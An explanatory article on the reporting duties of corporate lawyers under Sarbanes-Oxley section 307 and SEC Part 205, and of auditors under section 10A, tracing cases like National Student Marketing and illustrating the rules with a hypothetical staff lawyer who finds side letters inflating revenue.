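# Mandatory reporting duties of corporate lawyers and auditors, and whether such duties could bind evaluators of AI systems

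## Whom corporate lawyers and auditors serve, and why the law asks them to report

American law requires corporate lawyers and auditors to report suspected wrongdoing at the public companies that pay them. A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must take it to the company's senior officers and, if they do not deal with it, to the board of directors. An auditor, the outside accountant who examines a company's accounts, must also report certain illegal acts to the board, and in some cases the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, must then be told. Congress created the auditors' duty in 1995 and the lawyers' duty in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Both duties concern issuers, meaning companies that have registered securities with the SEC, must file reports with it or have a registration pending. Whether a similar duty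 could bind the outside organisations that test artificial intelligence models for the companies that build them depends partly on how these duties have worked.

### The client and the people who speak for it

A corporation can act only through people. Its shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. The company's own lawyers work under a chief legal officer, who usually answers to the chief executive, and outside law firms take instructions from either of these two officers. The board's audit committee, made up of directors who hold no job in the company, oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. The SEC receives the reports that issuers must publish, and it can investigate issuers, sue them and bar professionals from practising before it, but it does not manage issuers or vouch for them.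 Lawyers prepare or help to prepare much of what the SEC receives, according to its *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), and investors rely on the same documents when they decide what to buy.

Each state has its own conduct rules for lawyers, most of them based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national body. These rules make clear that a company's lawyer represents the organization itself, as in Nebraska's version, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client*. But the lawyer may ordinarily report to the company's authorised agents and take direction from them, as the Texas version makes explicit in the University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 1.12 Organization as a Client*. A company can only communicate with its lawyer through people such as the chief executive, who can also hire a different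 lawyer.

A merger that closed on 31 October 1969 shows what this can lead to. Interstate National Corporation, an insurance group with about 1,200 shareholders, had agreed to merge with National Student Marketing, a fast-growing company that sold goods to students. Interstate's shareholders had voted for the deal after seeing accounts that showed a nine-month profit of about $700,000 for National Student Marketing. On the afternoon of the closing, National Student Marketing's accountants dictated a letter over the telephone listing $884,000 of corrections, which turned the profit into a loss.

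Interstate's lawyer, Max Meyer, was a director and shareholder of the company and a personal friend of its chief executive. Meyer, his law partner and the chief executive read the letter less than two hours before a filing deadline, and conferred in private with others from the company. Holding a second shareholder vote would have meant missing the final date in the merger agreement, and a delay might have ended the deal or caused both companies' share prices to fall sharply. The directors chose to go ahead. Neither lawyer tried to stop them, and Meyer himself announced that Interstate was ready.

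The SEC sued, and in *SEC. and Exchange Com'n v. Nat. Student Marketing*, the trial judge, Parker (1978), found that both lawyers had aided a securities fraud. He held that they were required, at the least, to say at the closing that the corrections were material (important enough to matter to a reasonable investor) and that the merger must wait until the shareholders had seen them and voted again. By staying silent, the lawyers breached that duty and made the closing look legitimate. They warned that such a duty would make counsel timid and clients less candid. Parker answered that courts would not lightly second-guess a lawyer's view of what is material, but that nobody could have doubted these corrections were. He still refused to grant the SEC an injunction, because he saw no reasonable likelihood that the defendants would offend again.

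Meyer's case is extreme, since he sold some of his new shares soon afterwards and expected to profit. Most lawyers have only their fees and their standing with the client at stake. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* (2022) that these are enough to sway a lawyer's advice. She described specialists who compete for clients and feel pressure to give managers the answer they want. She acknowledged that concern for reputation should discourage this, but said that disappointing managers can also damage a lawyer's reputation. Lee had seen such conduct several times in 25 years of securities practice and thought it far from the norm, but that is her impression, and nobody has counted the cases.

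### Reporting up, reporting out, and what a lawyer must keep secret

Reporting up means telling higher and higher levels of the company, ending with its board. Reporting out means telling someone outside the company, usually a regulator. The law treats the two so differently because lawyers have obligations of secrecy, one broad and one narrow.

Confidentiality covers all information relating to the lawyer's work for the client, whatever its source, as the official comment published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes explains. Privilege is narrower. In court and similar proceedings, it prevents an opponent or the government from compelling disclosure of communications between lawyer and client about legal advice. If a supplier tells a company's lawyer that the company's warehouse is empty, the lawyer must keep the remark confidential, but it is not privileged because it did not pass between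 lawyer and client. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), which the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, has summarised, the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what ordinary employees, not just executives, tell company lawyers during a legal investigation.

Reporting up therefore discloses nothing to an outsider, because the board is part of the client, and the part with the most authority. A lawyer who reports to the SEC, however, reveals a confidence and may also put attorney-client privilege at risk.

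The ABA has changed its position on when a company's lawyer may report outside the company, but it has never required the lawyer to do so. According to Simon (2002), in *Rules for Lawyers Practicing Before SEC*, a 1980 draft of the ABA's model rules would have let a lawyer disclose confidences if the board insisted on a clear violation of law that was likely to cause the company substantial injury. In 1983 the ABA's delegates replaced that provision with one saying that the lawyer "may resign". The current American Bar Association text is closer to the 1980 draft. If the board fails to act, the lawyer "may reveal" information outside the company, but does not break the rule by staying silent towards outsiders. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.13*, which governs lawyers in Washington, does not give them this wider permission.

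### Auditors, lawyers and the gatekeeper idea

The company pays for an audit, but the work is meant for outsiders. The auditor's signed opinion accompanies the accounts so that investors can trust figures they cannot check, and it is worthless to them unless the auditor is independent of the managers who prepared those figures. Informing the regulator therefore extends the auditor's public role. A lawyer, however, advises the client in private, and the quality of that advice depends on the client's candour, so a lawyer who informs the regulator seems to abandon that private role.

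Some regulators have long thought this contrast too sharp, and Lee collects their statements. A.A. Sommer, an SEC commissioner, told New York lawyers in 1974 that in securities matters other than advocacy they would have to work more like auditors: independent, sceptical of what managers told them, and ready to resign. Harvey Pitt, who chaired the SEC in 2002, said that company lawyers and outside auditors have quite similar responsibilities because both serve shareholders. Some lawyers disagreed, holding that they owe their duty to the client alone, and in 2003 the law professor John Coffee described the bar as divided on the point.

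Stanley Sporkin, a former head of the SEC's enforcement division, recalled that his staff could never police every crooked promoter. But a promoter needed a lawyer, an accountant, a broker and perhaps a banker to reach the market, and there were far fewer of these professionals to watch. Sporkin called this approach to enforcement the access strategy. Such a professional later became known as a gatekeeper, an outsider whose approval a company needs and who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding it.

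How much a gatekeeper can prevent depends on how badly the company needs the approval. The 1969 merger agreement made closing conditional on a comfort letter from each side's accountants and a legal opinion from each side's counsel, but it let either board waive any condition owed to its company. Interstate's representatives closed the merger even though the comfort letter they received did not contain what the agreement required.

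Auditors faced a different pressure, because their firms were collecting large consulting fees from the companies they were supposed to be tough on. In the Senate debate of July 2002, Paul Sarbanes, the chief author of that year's reform bill, complained that so-called gatekeepers were not doing their job (Congressional Record, 2002). His bill restricted auditors' consulting work and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of public companies and inspects them under SEC supervision. An amendment extended the bill to lawyers, addressing a dispute that was already thirty years old.

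### From the SEC's cases to section 307

Under a long-standing rule of practice, first numbered 2(e) and now 102(e), the SEC could suspend or bar professionals for improper conduct. By early 1982 it had used the rule against lawyers more than 100 times in 46 years. Greene (1982), in *Lawyer Disciplinary Proceedings Before the Securities and Exchange Commission*, explained that most of those cases caused little argument, since they followed a conviction, a disbarment or a court injunction, or ended by consent. But the 1972 complaint over the National Student Marketing merger alarmed the bar. In it the SEC alleged that the lawyers should have "blown the whistle" on their client. The SEC later withdrew that allegation, and Parker, who found that the lawyers had done nothing to delay the closing, saw no need to define the full extent of their duty. By then the ABA had passed a resolution on the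 subject. Sommer, still an SEC commissioner in 1975, said the resolution and the formal report with it "fairly breathed fire".

The next large case, *Carter and Johnson*, concerned two lawyers for the National Telephone Company. According to Casebriefs, they repeatedly urged its chief executive to disclose the company's true position, and he refused. He was also chairman, treasurer and controlling stockholder, according to the 1979 decision by the SEC's administrative law judge, Tracy, in *In the Matter of William R. Carter and Charles J. Johnson, Jr*. That left the lawyers with few people to appeal to besides the rest of the board. The judge faulted them for not going over the chief executive's head. In February 1981 the SEC reversed his decision. It found that the lawyers had not aided the fraud, and that it could not say with certainty that any recognised professional standard had required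 more of them.

But the SEC announced its own standard for future cases. If a lawyer with significant responsibility for a client's disclosures learns of a substantial and continuing failure to make them, the lawyer must take prompt steps to end it. Advising the managers might be enough at first, but if they ignored the advice, the lawyer might have to go to the board. Bar associations objected strongly, and the SEC drew back. Within a year its new general counsel, Edward Greene, said that the SEC had neither the time nor the expertise to write a code of conduct for lawyers. He also worried that the threat of discipline would make lawyers represent their clients less zealously. By 1988 the SEC said it generally disciplined lawyers only after a court or an administrative decision had found a violation. It did not repeal the 1981 standard, however, and in a 1992 report on a brokerage firm it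 even said that a legal officer who learns of misconduct must act, if necessary by going to the board, resigning or telling regulators.

In 1995, Congress required auditors to report illegal acts by adding section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. Lawyers had no comparable duty when Enron failed in December 2001. According to Keyko and Gross, investors later alleged that law firms and the auditor Arthur Andersen had helped with Enron's deceptions to keep earning lucrative fees from the company. Early in 2002, more than forty law professors asked SEC chairman Harvey Pitt to require lawyers to report misconduct up to the board. The SEC's general counsel replied in March that such a large change should come from Congress.

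John Edwards, a senator from North Carolina who had practised law for twenty years, took up the invitation on 10 July 2002, when he offered an amendment with Michael Enzi, an accountant, and Jon Corzine, a former company head. Edwards was concerned about the conflict between the client and its managers. He told the Senate that corporate lawyers go to lunch with the chief executive or the finance chief and return their calls because those are the people who hire them, and that some lawyers had come to forget that neither is the client. Enzi said he normally favoured state regulation of professionals, but that the state bars had failed here. They had no specific rule and did little to enforce their general ones. He called the objection about privilege "ludicrous" because every report would stay inside the corporation, and he cited the professors' point that section 10A already demanded more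 of auditors.

Edwards presented the amendment as an order to the SEC to resume what it had been doing twenty years earlier. The record only partly supports him. The SEC had sued lawyers and announced a standard, then retreated when the bar protested. But Greene said in 1982 that, to his knowledge, the SEC had never disciplined a lawyer solely for falling short of professional standards. Congress therefore came closer to creating a new duty than to reviving an old one.

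President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which included the amendment as section 307, on 30 July 2002. Edwards's draft had covered any material violation of law by the company or its agents, but the final text covers a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty (the obligation of directors and officers to act in the company's interest) or a "similar violation". Congress ordered the SEC to write minimum standards of conduct for issuers' lawyers within 180 days. These had to include a rule requiring lawyers to report evidence of such a violation first to the chief legal officer or the chief executive and then, if the response was not appropriate, to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. That autumn, Simon noticed that Congress had not said what a lawyer should do if the board also failed to act.

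## What the SEC's rule requires of lawyers

On 21 November 2002, the SEC published a draft of the rules that Congress had ordered. It received 167 comment letters by the deadline, 44 of them from abroad, and adopted the final version on 29 January 2003, according to the release explaining the final rules. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003) took effect that August and have not changed since. Lawyers call them Part 205, after their place in the SEC's regulations. They set a minimum. A state may demand more of its lawyers, but Part 205 prevails where a state's standard conflicts with it. The draft would also have required some lawyers to resign and alert the SEC, but the SEC held that proposal back for further comment.

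In a hypothetical case, Reyes is a staff lawyer at a listed company that makes medical scanners. She works directly under the general counsel, the company's chief legal officer, and is checking whether the next quarterly report meets the securities laws. In a salesman's emails, she finds signed letters promising three distributors that they can return any scanner they cannot resell and need not pay for a scanner until they resell it. The sales contracts don't include these terms, and the company has counted all $30 million of the sales as revenue. If the letters are binding, most of that money is probably not revenue yet, and the quarter's profit becomes a loss.

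At several points, Reyes can comply fully with Part 205 without anyone outside the company learning about the letters, and at one of them no one inside learns about them either.

### Which lawyers and which companies

Part 205 covers lawyers "appearing and practicing before the Commission". This includes lawyers who do business with the SEC on an issuer's behalf or defend the issuer in an SEC investigation. It also includes lawyers who advise on securities law about a document they have notice will be submitted to the SEC, or about whether something must be submitted. The lawyer must be acting as the issuer's lawyer, whether as an employee or from an outside firm, so a sales director with a law licence has no duty under the rule.

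The ABA wanted the rule to cover only lawyers with significant responsibility for a company's compliance with securities law. A group of 50 academics wanted it to cover lawyers who draft or advise but never sign, because managers could otherwise avoid the rule by keeping lawyers' signatures off filings. The SEC mostly agreed with the academics, but it exempted lawyers who prepare a document, such as a contract, without notice that anyone will file it.

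Reyes falls under the rule because she is advising on a document that she knows the company will file. Her colleague who negotiated the distributors' contracts is not covered, because he never deals with filings. If he had found the letters instead, Part 205 would have required nothing of him, and he could lawfully have taken the matter no further.

Most foreign lawyers can also avoid coverage by the rule, either by not advising on American law or by consulting American counsel on any work before the SEC. But a Canadian lawyer who independently advises a company on its SEC filings must comply, unless Canadian law forbids it.

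Part 205 applies only if the company is an issuer. A private company preparing to sell shares to the public becomes an issuer when it files for registration, before it has sold any shares, and stops being one if it withdraws the filing. A private company that has not filed is outside the rule, whatever its lawyers discover. Foreign governments that issue bonds are exempt. A lawyer for an issuer's subsidiary can be covered if the work is for the parent's benefit. The SEC estimated in 2003 that there were about 18,200 issuers.

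### What sets off the duty

Reyes must report once she "becomes aware" of evidence of a material violation by the company or by any of its officers, directors, employees or agents. The rule covers the violations Congress listed in section 307, including "similar" ones, whether they arise under federal or state law. The SEC kept the established securities-law meaning of "material" but did not define "similar", so it is unclear how far the duty extends beyond financial wrongdoing, for instance to a company that conceals a dangerous product.

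To count as "evidence" under the rule, information must be credible and strong enough that a prudent and competent lawyer would be unreasonable "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The draft used a plainer test, which was whether the information would lead a lawyer, acting reasonably, to believe that there was a violation. Under the final wording, a reasonable lawyer's suspicion is not enough. Careful lawyers often read the same papers differently, and the SEC accepted that a lawyer can act in a range of ways without being unreasonable, so evidence on which such lawyers would disagree does not trigger the duty.

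The conclusion the lawyer has to reach, however, is fairly modest. The SEC explained that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but need not mean more likely than not, and it gave no figure. A one-in-three chance of a violation might be enough if every reasonable lawyer would see at least that much of a chance. Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, in *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley*, call the rule's double negative "troublesome" and find "reasonably likely" ambiguous. A practitioner's critique, Mondaq's *The Perplexity and Perversity of the New Lawyer Conduct Rules*, calls the rules as a whole "unnecessarily perplexing" for such modest goals.

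Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted lawyers instead to have to report only when they actually believed there was a violation. The ABA proposed "knows" as the standard. The SEC refused, so a lawyer cannot escape the duty by sincerely failing to see what any competent colleague would have seen. The test does take account of circumstances, including the lawyer's experience, the time available, familiarity with the client and whether there were other lawyers to consult. A securities specialist may therefore have to report what a newly qualified tax lawyer could excusably miss. Richard Painter, a law professor, had suggested that possible violations go to the chief legal officer and likely ones to the board, but the SEC chose a single threshold.

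Gossip, hearsay and innuendo do not trigger the duty to report, and neither do facts from which the lawyer should, in hindsight, have inferred a violation. If Reyes had only heard over lunch that the sales team "plays games" with distributors, she would have had no duty to report it. The signed letters are different because a competent lawyer who read them would almost certainly see a real chance that the quarterly report is wrong.

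Suppose instead that Reyes had found only one email, in which the salesman promised to "look after" a distributor if stock moved slowly. Some careful lawyers would read that as an offer to accept returns, and others as sales talk, so Reyes could lawfully say nothing, even to the general counsel. The board would then never learn about the question.

### From the chief legal officer to the board

With the letters in hand, Reyes must report "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, either alone or together with the chief executive. Telling only the chief executive is not enough, although Congress's wording would have allowed it.

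A lawyer may report in person, by telephone or in writing. The SEC's draft rule would have required her to keep a record of the report and of the reply. The SEC expected written records to make everyone more careful and to protect the lawyer later. It cited a law firm associate who had written down why he was resigning over a client's disclosures. A court then dismissed him from the lawsuit about them. But almost everyone who commented on the requirement opposed it. Lawyers warned that managers would be less frank with someone who was taking notes, and that the notes would become a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence" for anyone who sued the company. The SEC dropped the requirement, reasoning that prudent lawyers would consider writing to the client anyway. A report may therefore leave no record, which makes it difficult to learn how often lawyers make one.

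The general counsel must now start whatever inquiry he reasonably believes is appropriate. If he determines that there is no violation, he must tell Reyes and explain why. Unless he reasonably believes that there is no violation, he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to make an "appropriate response", and tell Reyes what it is. The draft rule would have required him to take "any necessary steps to ensure" such a response. Critics pointed out that a chief legal officer usually cannot discipline staff in other departments or publish corrections without other executives' agreement.

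Reyes then has to judge whether the response is appropriate. It is appropriate, and her duty ends, if it leads her to reasonably believe any one of three things.

Reyes may come to believe there was no violation. For example, the head of sales might produce later letters, signed before the quarter ended, in which the distributors gave up their right to return the scanners. The general counsel's word alone would not be enough, because otherwise any company could dispose of a report by having its chief legal officer deny the violation. Reyes has to consider how strong the evidence is, how serious the apparent violation is and how thoroughly anyone has investigated it.

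She may believe that the company has fixed the problem. If the finance department removes the $30 million before the report goes out and the company stops the practice, she does not have to do anything more, and no outsider ever has to learn of the letters. If the company had already published the figures, it would also have had to address the past violation, and it is hard to see how it could do that without a correction that investors would notice.

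The third possibility is that the company, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee, has had a lawyer review the evidence. The response is then appropriate if the company has substantially carried out the recommendations the lawyer made after a reasonable investigation, or if the lawyer has advised that he or she could put forward a "colorable defense" in any investigation or lawsuit about the letters. A colorable defense is one that a lawyer may properly present to a tribunal. It needs some basis in fact and in law, or in a good-faith argument for changing the law, and it can consist simply of making the SEC prove its case.

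Of these endings, the colorable defence gives the company the most latitude, because a defence can be colorable even if it will probably fail. The SEC required the board's consent so that a chief legal officer could not bury a report by hiring a lawyer to find a weak defence. It also agreed with commenters that no company has a right to use a lawyer to conceal a continuing violation. But the clause does not require the company to change its accounts. If the company's outside firm advises that the distributors' letters were arguably not binding, Reyes may be able to take no further action, even with the $30 million still in the company's financial report.

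If Reyes does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time (the rule sets no number of days), she must go to the board's audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, she must go to another committee made up only of directors the company does not employ, or to the full board if there is no such committee. She may, but need not, skip the general counsel and the chief executive if she reasonably believes that reporting to them would be futile, for example because both had approved the letters.

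Suppose the audit committee hears Reyes out and decides to file the report unchanged. She must explain to the committee members, and to the officers she told earlier, why she finds their response inadequate. Part 205 then requires nothing more of her, even if the company publishes the false figure. She need not resign, tell the auditor or inform the SEC. Other law still limits what she does next. If she helped complete a report she knew to be false, she would risk being found to have aided a fraud, as Judge Parker found the lawyers in the 1969 merger had.

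If Reyes believes the general counsel dismissed her for reporting, she may tell the board so. The SEC added this provision to stop a general counsel from keeping a report from the board by dismissing the lawyer who made it.

### Special committees, junior lawyers and investigators

A company can give its lawyers a shorter reporting path by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. The committee must include at least one audit committee member and at least two other directors whom the company does not employ. It must have written procedures for receiving reports confidentially, and it must exist before the report arrives. An existing committee, such as the audit committee, can take on the role if it meets these conditions.

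Once Reyes has told such a committee about the letters, her duty is over. She does not have to judge the response or learn what it was. The committee decides whether to investigate and recommends a remedy by majority vote. If the company fails in a material respect to adopt that remedy, the committee may notify the SEC but does not have to. The draft rule would have let the committee direct the company to act, and business groups objected that a committee cannot give orders to its own board.

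Supporters could say that directors with a defined responsibility are better placed than a staff lawyer to judge a remedy. The arrangement also frees the lawyer from having to keep pressing the issue, and the rule obliges no one else to do so. Several law professors predicted that many companies would adopt it for that reason, while other commenters doubted that directors would agree to serve. The SEC encouraged companies to form these committees and estimated, on little evidence, that 20 per cent of issuers, or 3,640, would do so.

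Junior lawyers can meet their duty by telling the lawyer who supervises them. If Reyes worked under a senior lawyer instead of the general counsel, she could tell that lawyer, who would then have to follow the reporting steps. If the senior lawyer decided that the letters did not meet the threshold, neither of them would have to tell anyone else. The draft would have made the senior lawyer record the reasons, but the SEC dropped that as well. Reyes could report further up herself if she reasonably believed that her supervisor had broken the rule, but she would not have to.

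The SEC declined to exempt junior lawyers entirely because they do much of the work and are at least as likely as their seniors to find evidence. It also does not treat every lawyer with a boss as a subordinate. A deputy general counsel who reports directly to the chief legal officer must go on to the audit committee if the chief's response is inadequate, and Reyes must do the same in the original case.

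Part 205 also covers the lawyers whom the company hires to investigate the letters, but with wide exceptions. An outside firm that the general counsel hires to investigate has no duty to report to the board if it gives him its findings and he passes them to the board or a suitable committee. If he and the firm each reasonably believe that there was no violation, he need not pass the findings on. A firm that he hires to defend the company is exempt as long as it can offer a colorable defence and he keeps the directors informed of the case. If a qualified legal compliance committee hires the firm for either task, the firm has no reporting duty at all.

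Commenters had argued that companies would hesitate to hire investigators who might report on them. The exceptions address that concern, and in most cases the directors still hear the result. But under the exceptions, the lawyers who learn the most about the letters may have the weakest duty to report them.

### Permission to tell the SEC

Although Part 205 never obliges Reyes to tell the SEC, section 205.3(d)(2) allows her to do so without the company's consent. She may reveal confidential information only so far as she reasonably believes necessary for one of three purposes:

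- to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or to investors;
- to prevent the company from committing or procuring perjury in an SEC investigation or proceeding, or from making false statements likely to deceive the SEC there;
- to repair the consequences of a material violation that has caused or may cause such injury, if the company used the lawyer's services to commit it.

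Before the company files the quarterly report, Reyes could rely on the first purpose, since investors would buy shares based on a false profit. The clause does not require her to go to the board first, but she would struggle to argue that disclosure was necessary while the audit committee might still correct the figure. Once the company has filed the report, she would have to rely on the third purpose unless further violations were coming. She could probably do so because she worked on the filing. Her colleague in contracts could not if his work played no part in the violation.

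Opponents said this permission would destroy clients' trust in their lawyers. The SEC replied that most states already allowed disclosure in such cases, and that it had seen no evidence of damage. It counted 37 states that let a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent a criminal fraud. A few states required disclosure. New Jersey, for example, required its lawyers to tell the proper authorities when that was necessary to prevent a client's fraud from doing substantial financial harm. Part 205 leaves such duties in force.

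Conflict arises in states that forbid disclosures the SEC permits. Section 205.6(c) protects a lawyer who "complies in good faith" with Part 205 from discipline under an inconsistent state standard. New York Legal Ethics reads that as immunity for a lawyer who discloses in good faith under the permission. The wording leaves some doubt, because a lawyer who uses a permission is not obviously complying with Part 205. The Washington State Bar took up the conflict before the rule took effect. Prezioso (2003), the SEC's general counsel, wrote to the bar about its draft opinion on 23 July in *Letter Regarding Washington State Bar Association's Proposed Opinion*, and the bar's governors adopted an interim opinion three days later.

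A company that shares privileged material with the SEC also risks losing the privilege against others. The SEC had proposed a clause preserving the privilege for material shared under a confidentiality agreement. It withdrew the clause because courts might not honour it, and shareholders suing a company that had relied on it could then obtain the same material.

### Penalties and private lawsuits

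A lawyer who violates Part 205 faces the civil penalties and other remedies that the SEC can seek for any breach of the securities laws. The SEC can also censure the lawyer or bar them, temporarily or permanently, from practising before it. The SEC already had a similar power under Rule 102(e), but Part 205 added a specific duty that lawyers can be disciplined for breaching.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule. Section 205.7 bars private lawsuits against a lawyer, law firm or issuer over compliance or non-compliance with it. Investors who lost money on the scanner company's shares could not sue Reyes for failing to report the letters, though they could still bring claims under other law, such as for fraud. An insurer had warned that the draft rule could raise lawyers' malpractice premiums by 10 to 50 per cent, and the SEC cited the ban on private lawsuits as one reason to expect a smaller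 effect. But the ban also means that the duty's force depends on how far the SEC chooses to enforce it.

### The American Bar Association's version

In August 2003, the month Part 205 took effect, the ABA's delegates changed two of its model rules, including Model Rule 1.6 on confidentiality. That rule had forbidden lawyers to reveal a client's secrets even to prevent a criminal fraud. The amendment allowed disclosure where the client is using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud that would harm others financially, as LawNext (2003) reported. It passed by 218 votes to 201, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bar Assn. Approves Ethics Rule Changes*, two years after the ABA had rejected nearly identical wording. In the Los Angeles Times' *ABA Code Targets Corporate Crimes*, legal ethics scholar Stephen Gillers called the change a "tectonic shift" towards weighing the interests of a client's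 victims.

Model Rule 1.13, which covers organisations as clients, is closer to Part 205. The Conference of Chief Justices (2003), which represents the heads of the state courts, supported amending the rule to clarify what a lawyer owes a corporate client. *Materials for PLR Presentation* (Matthews and Rossi) reprints the rule as it stood in May 2026.

| | Part 205 | Model Rule 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
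| What the lawyer must have | Credible evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely, on the objective test | Knowledge of the conduct |
| Which wrongdoing | Material violations of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and similar violations, even outside the lawyer's own assignment | Violations connected with the lawyer's work and likely to injure the organisation substantially |
| Where the report goes | Chief legal officer, then audit committee or board | Higher authority, up to the board if the circumstances warrant it |
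| Telling outsiders | Lawyer may tell the SEC | Lawyer may tell any outsider, but only after the board fails to deal with a clear violation |
| A lawyer dismissed for reporting | May tell the board | Must take steps to make sure that the board knows |

Under the Model Rule, a lawyer must take the matter to a higher authority in the organisation unless he or she reasonably believes that the organisation's best interest does not require it. Part 205 gives Reyes no such discretion once she has the evidence and has not received an appropriate response. In California's version, the word "knows" narrows the duty considerably. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Risk Management New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations* explains that a lawyer there must report only if he or she actually knows that someone in the organisation is acting, or intends to act, in a way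 the rule covers.

The two permissions to tell outsiders also protect different people. Under Model Rule 1.13, Reyes would have to believe that the violation was reasonably certain to injure the company itself. A false profit figure may hurt investors at once and the company only later, if the truth comes out. The violation must also be ongoing or threatened, according to the official comment to Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.13*. A lawyer the company hired to investigate or defend cannot use this permission. Model Rule 1.6 would help Reyes more, because it covers harm to others and the company was using her work to produce the report.

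Cohen and his co-authors argue that Part 205 largely restates duties that lawyers for organisations already had. Their argument is persuasive about who should receive the report, because a lawyer who knew of a serious violation could hardly have served the company well by keeping its board in the dark. It is less persuasive about what triggers the duty to report, which no longer depends on what the lawyer actually knows, and about enforcement, which the SEC now shares with the states.

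The ABA's text binds nobody until a state adopts it, and state rules differ. The rule published by Washington Courts includes the ABA provision that permits lawyers to report outside the company. The New York City Bar Association urged New York to adopt the same provision, calling it "narrow but necessary". New York's rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 22 § 1200.1.13*, still allows disclosure only where the state's ordinary confidentiality rule does. Vermont's rule, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 1.13*, goes beyond both the ABA's and the SEC's. It requires disclosure if the board fails to act and the result is reasonably certain to be a harm that Vermont's confidentiality rule already obliges lawyers to disclose.

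## What section 10A requires of auditors

Section 10A goes further than Part 205, which never obliges a lawyer to tell the SEC. If a serious illegal act remains uncorrected, the company must notify the SEC, and if it doesn't, its auditor must. But the auditor first has to reach several conclusions, and the company can usually end the process by fixing the problem.

Auditing standards already required auditors to inform managers and directors of illegal acts, as the SEC (1996) noted when it proposed rules under section 10A. Congress added the "as soon as practicable" deadline and the report to the SEC. In 1992, a House committee considering an earlier version of the bill had wanted the SEC to get a warning sooner than companies' ordinary filings provided one.

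### From a suspicion to the audit committee

The duty starts when an audit firm, during an audit that securities law requires, becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". The act need not be material to the accounts. The U.S. Code defines an illegal act as one that violates any law, or any regulation with the force of law, so dumping waste in a river counts as well as forging an invoice. According to DiBianco and Lawrence's *Investigation and Reporting Obligations Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act* (2007), the SEC's staff include even employees' personal misconduct unconnected with the business. The act need not be intentional either. According to JD Supra's *Understand the Auditor’s Reporting Provision*, the SEC's position is that an unintentional failure to keep accurate books is enough.

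In practice the SEC has been less demanding. DiBianco and Lawrence, who practised at a law firm that defends companies, found that the settled cases concerned possible illegal acts that directly affected the accounts, and that the auditors had usually missed several warnings. The British firm PKF, for example, audited the 2000 accounts of the software company AremisSoft. None of the written confirmations it collected of what customers owed were originals, many were in similar handwriting and many came back at about the same time. PKF also knew that another accounting firm disputed the revenue from three contracts. The SEC alleged that PKF reported none of its suspicions to AremisSoft's managers, board or audit committee.

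In another case, a PricewaterhouseCoopers partner could not get documents to support a $9.5 million sale by Anicom, a cable distributor that had recorded the revenue without shipping the goods. He already knew of an internal investigation into fraudulent billing at the company. The SEC found that he should have begun section 10A procedures. DiBianco and Lawrence think it "highly debatable" whether one doubtful sale would have triggered those procedures without that history. But the statutory words "may have occurred" set a low threshold, so a cautious auditor has good reason to start asking questions before warnings accumulate.

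The firm must then determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it must consider the possible effect on the accounts, including fines, penalties and damages. It must inform the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and make sure that the audit committee, or the full board if there is no committee, is adequately informed. Managers may tell the committee themselves, but the auditor has to be satisfied that they have done so. The committee need not hear about an act that is "clearly inconsequential".

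Auditors generally consider whether an act is illegal to be a question for lawyers. DiBianco and Lawrence explain that the company therefore usually investigates through its own legal staff or an outside law firm, sometimes under the audit committee's supervision. The auditor may stop some or all of its work until the investigation ends, which practitioners call "pencils down". This gives the auditor considerable influence, because a delay in the accounts becomes public and can put the company in breach of its loan agreements. But the auditor also relies heavily on an investigation that its client controls and pays for.

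The company may also hesitate to show the auditor what its lawyers found. In 2002 a federal court in New York held that a company lost legal protection for a committee's minutes by giving them to its auditor, partly because an auditor acts as a "public watchdog". But in 2006 the same court held that another company kept its protection after sharing an internal report on possible fraud. Some companies therefore brief the auditor orally, though the auditor usually writes a summary, which a regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit may later seek.

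### The three conditions for a formal report

Once the audit committee is adequately informed, the auditor must report formally to the full board only if it concludes that all three of these conditions hold:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the company's financial statements;
- senior management has not taken "timely and appropriate remedial actions", and the board has not made it do so;
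- the failure to act is reasonably expected to justify the auditor's resignation or an audit opinion that departs from the standard one.

This formal report, the section 10A report, is the only one that must lead to a notice to the SEC. A small illegal payment may never lead to such a notice, although the auditor must consider possible fines as well as the payment itself.

The company has the most control over the second condition. It might remedy the problem by dismissing staff, correcting past accounts, disclosing what happened or changing its procedures. If the company and the auditor agree on the remedy, no section 10A report is due, and the SEC may never learn of the matter from either. A company can avoid a report even if it acts only after the auditor has caught it, so Congress evidently cared more about correction than punishment here.

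Under the third condition, the duty to report depends on how the company's failure to act affects the auditor's own work. Suppose a company accurately discloses a bribe and the likely fines but keeps the manager who paid it. The auditor might still be able to give a standard opinion. It would then have to report only if the company's failure to act could justify resigning.

The Journal of Accountancy left out these conditions in a February 2012 quiz about an auditor who concludes that a listed client has violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. According to the answer key, the auditor should take every step on the list except disclosing the act to the SEC. Two senior SEC enforcement officials replied in the same journal, in *More on auditors’ reporting duties to the SEC* (2012), that this was misleading because the key did not address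 whether the company had taken timely and appropriate remedial measures. An auditor ordinarily keeps such a matter within the company but must be ready to go to the SEC if the company will not correct it.

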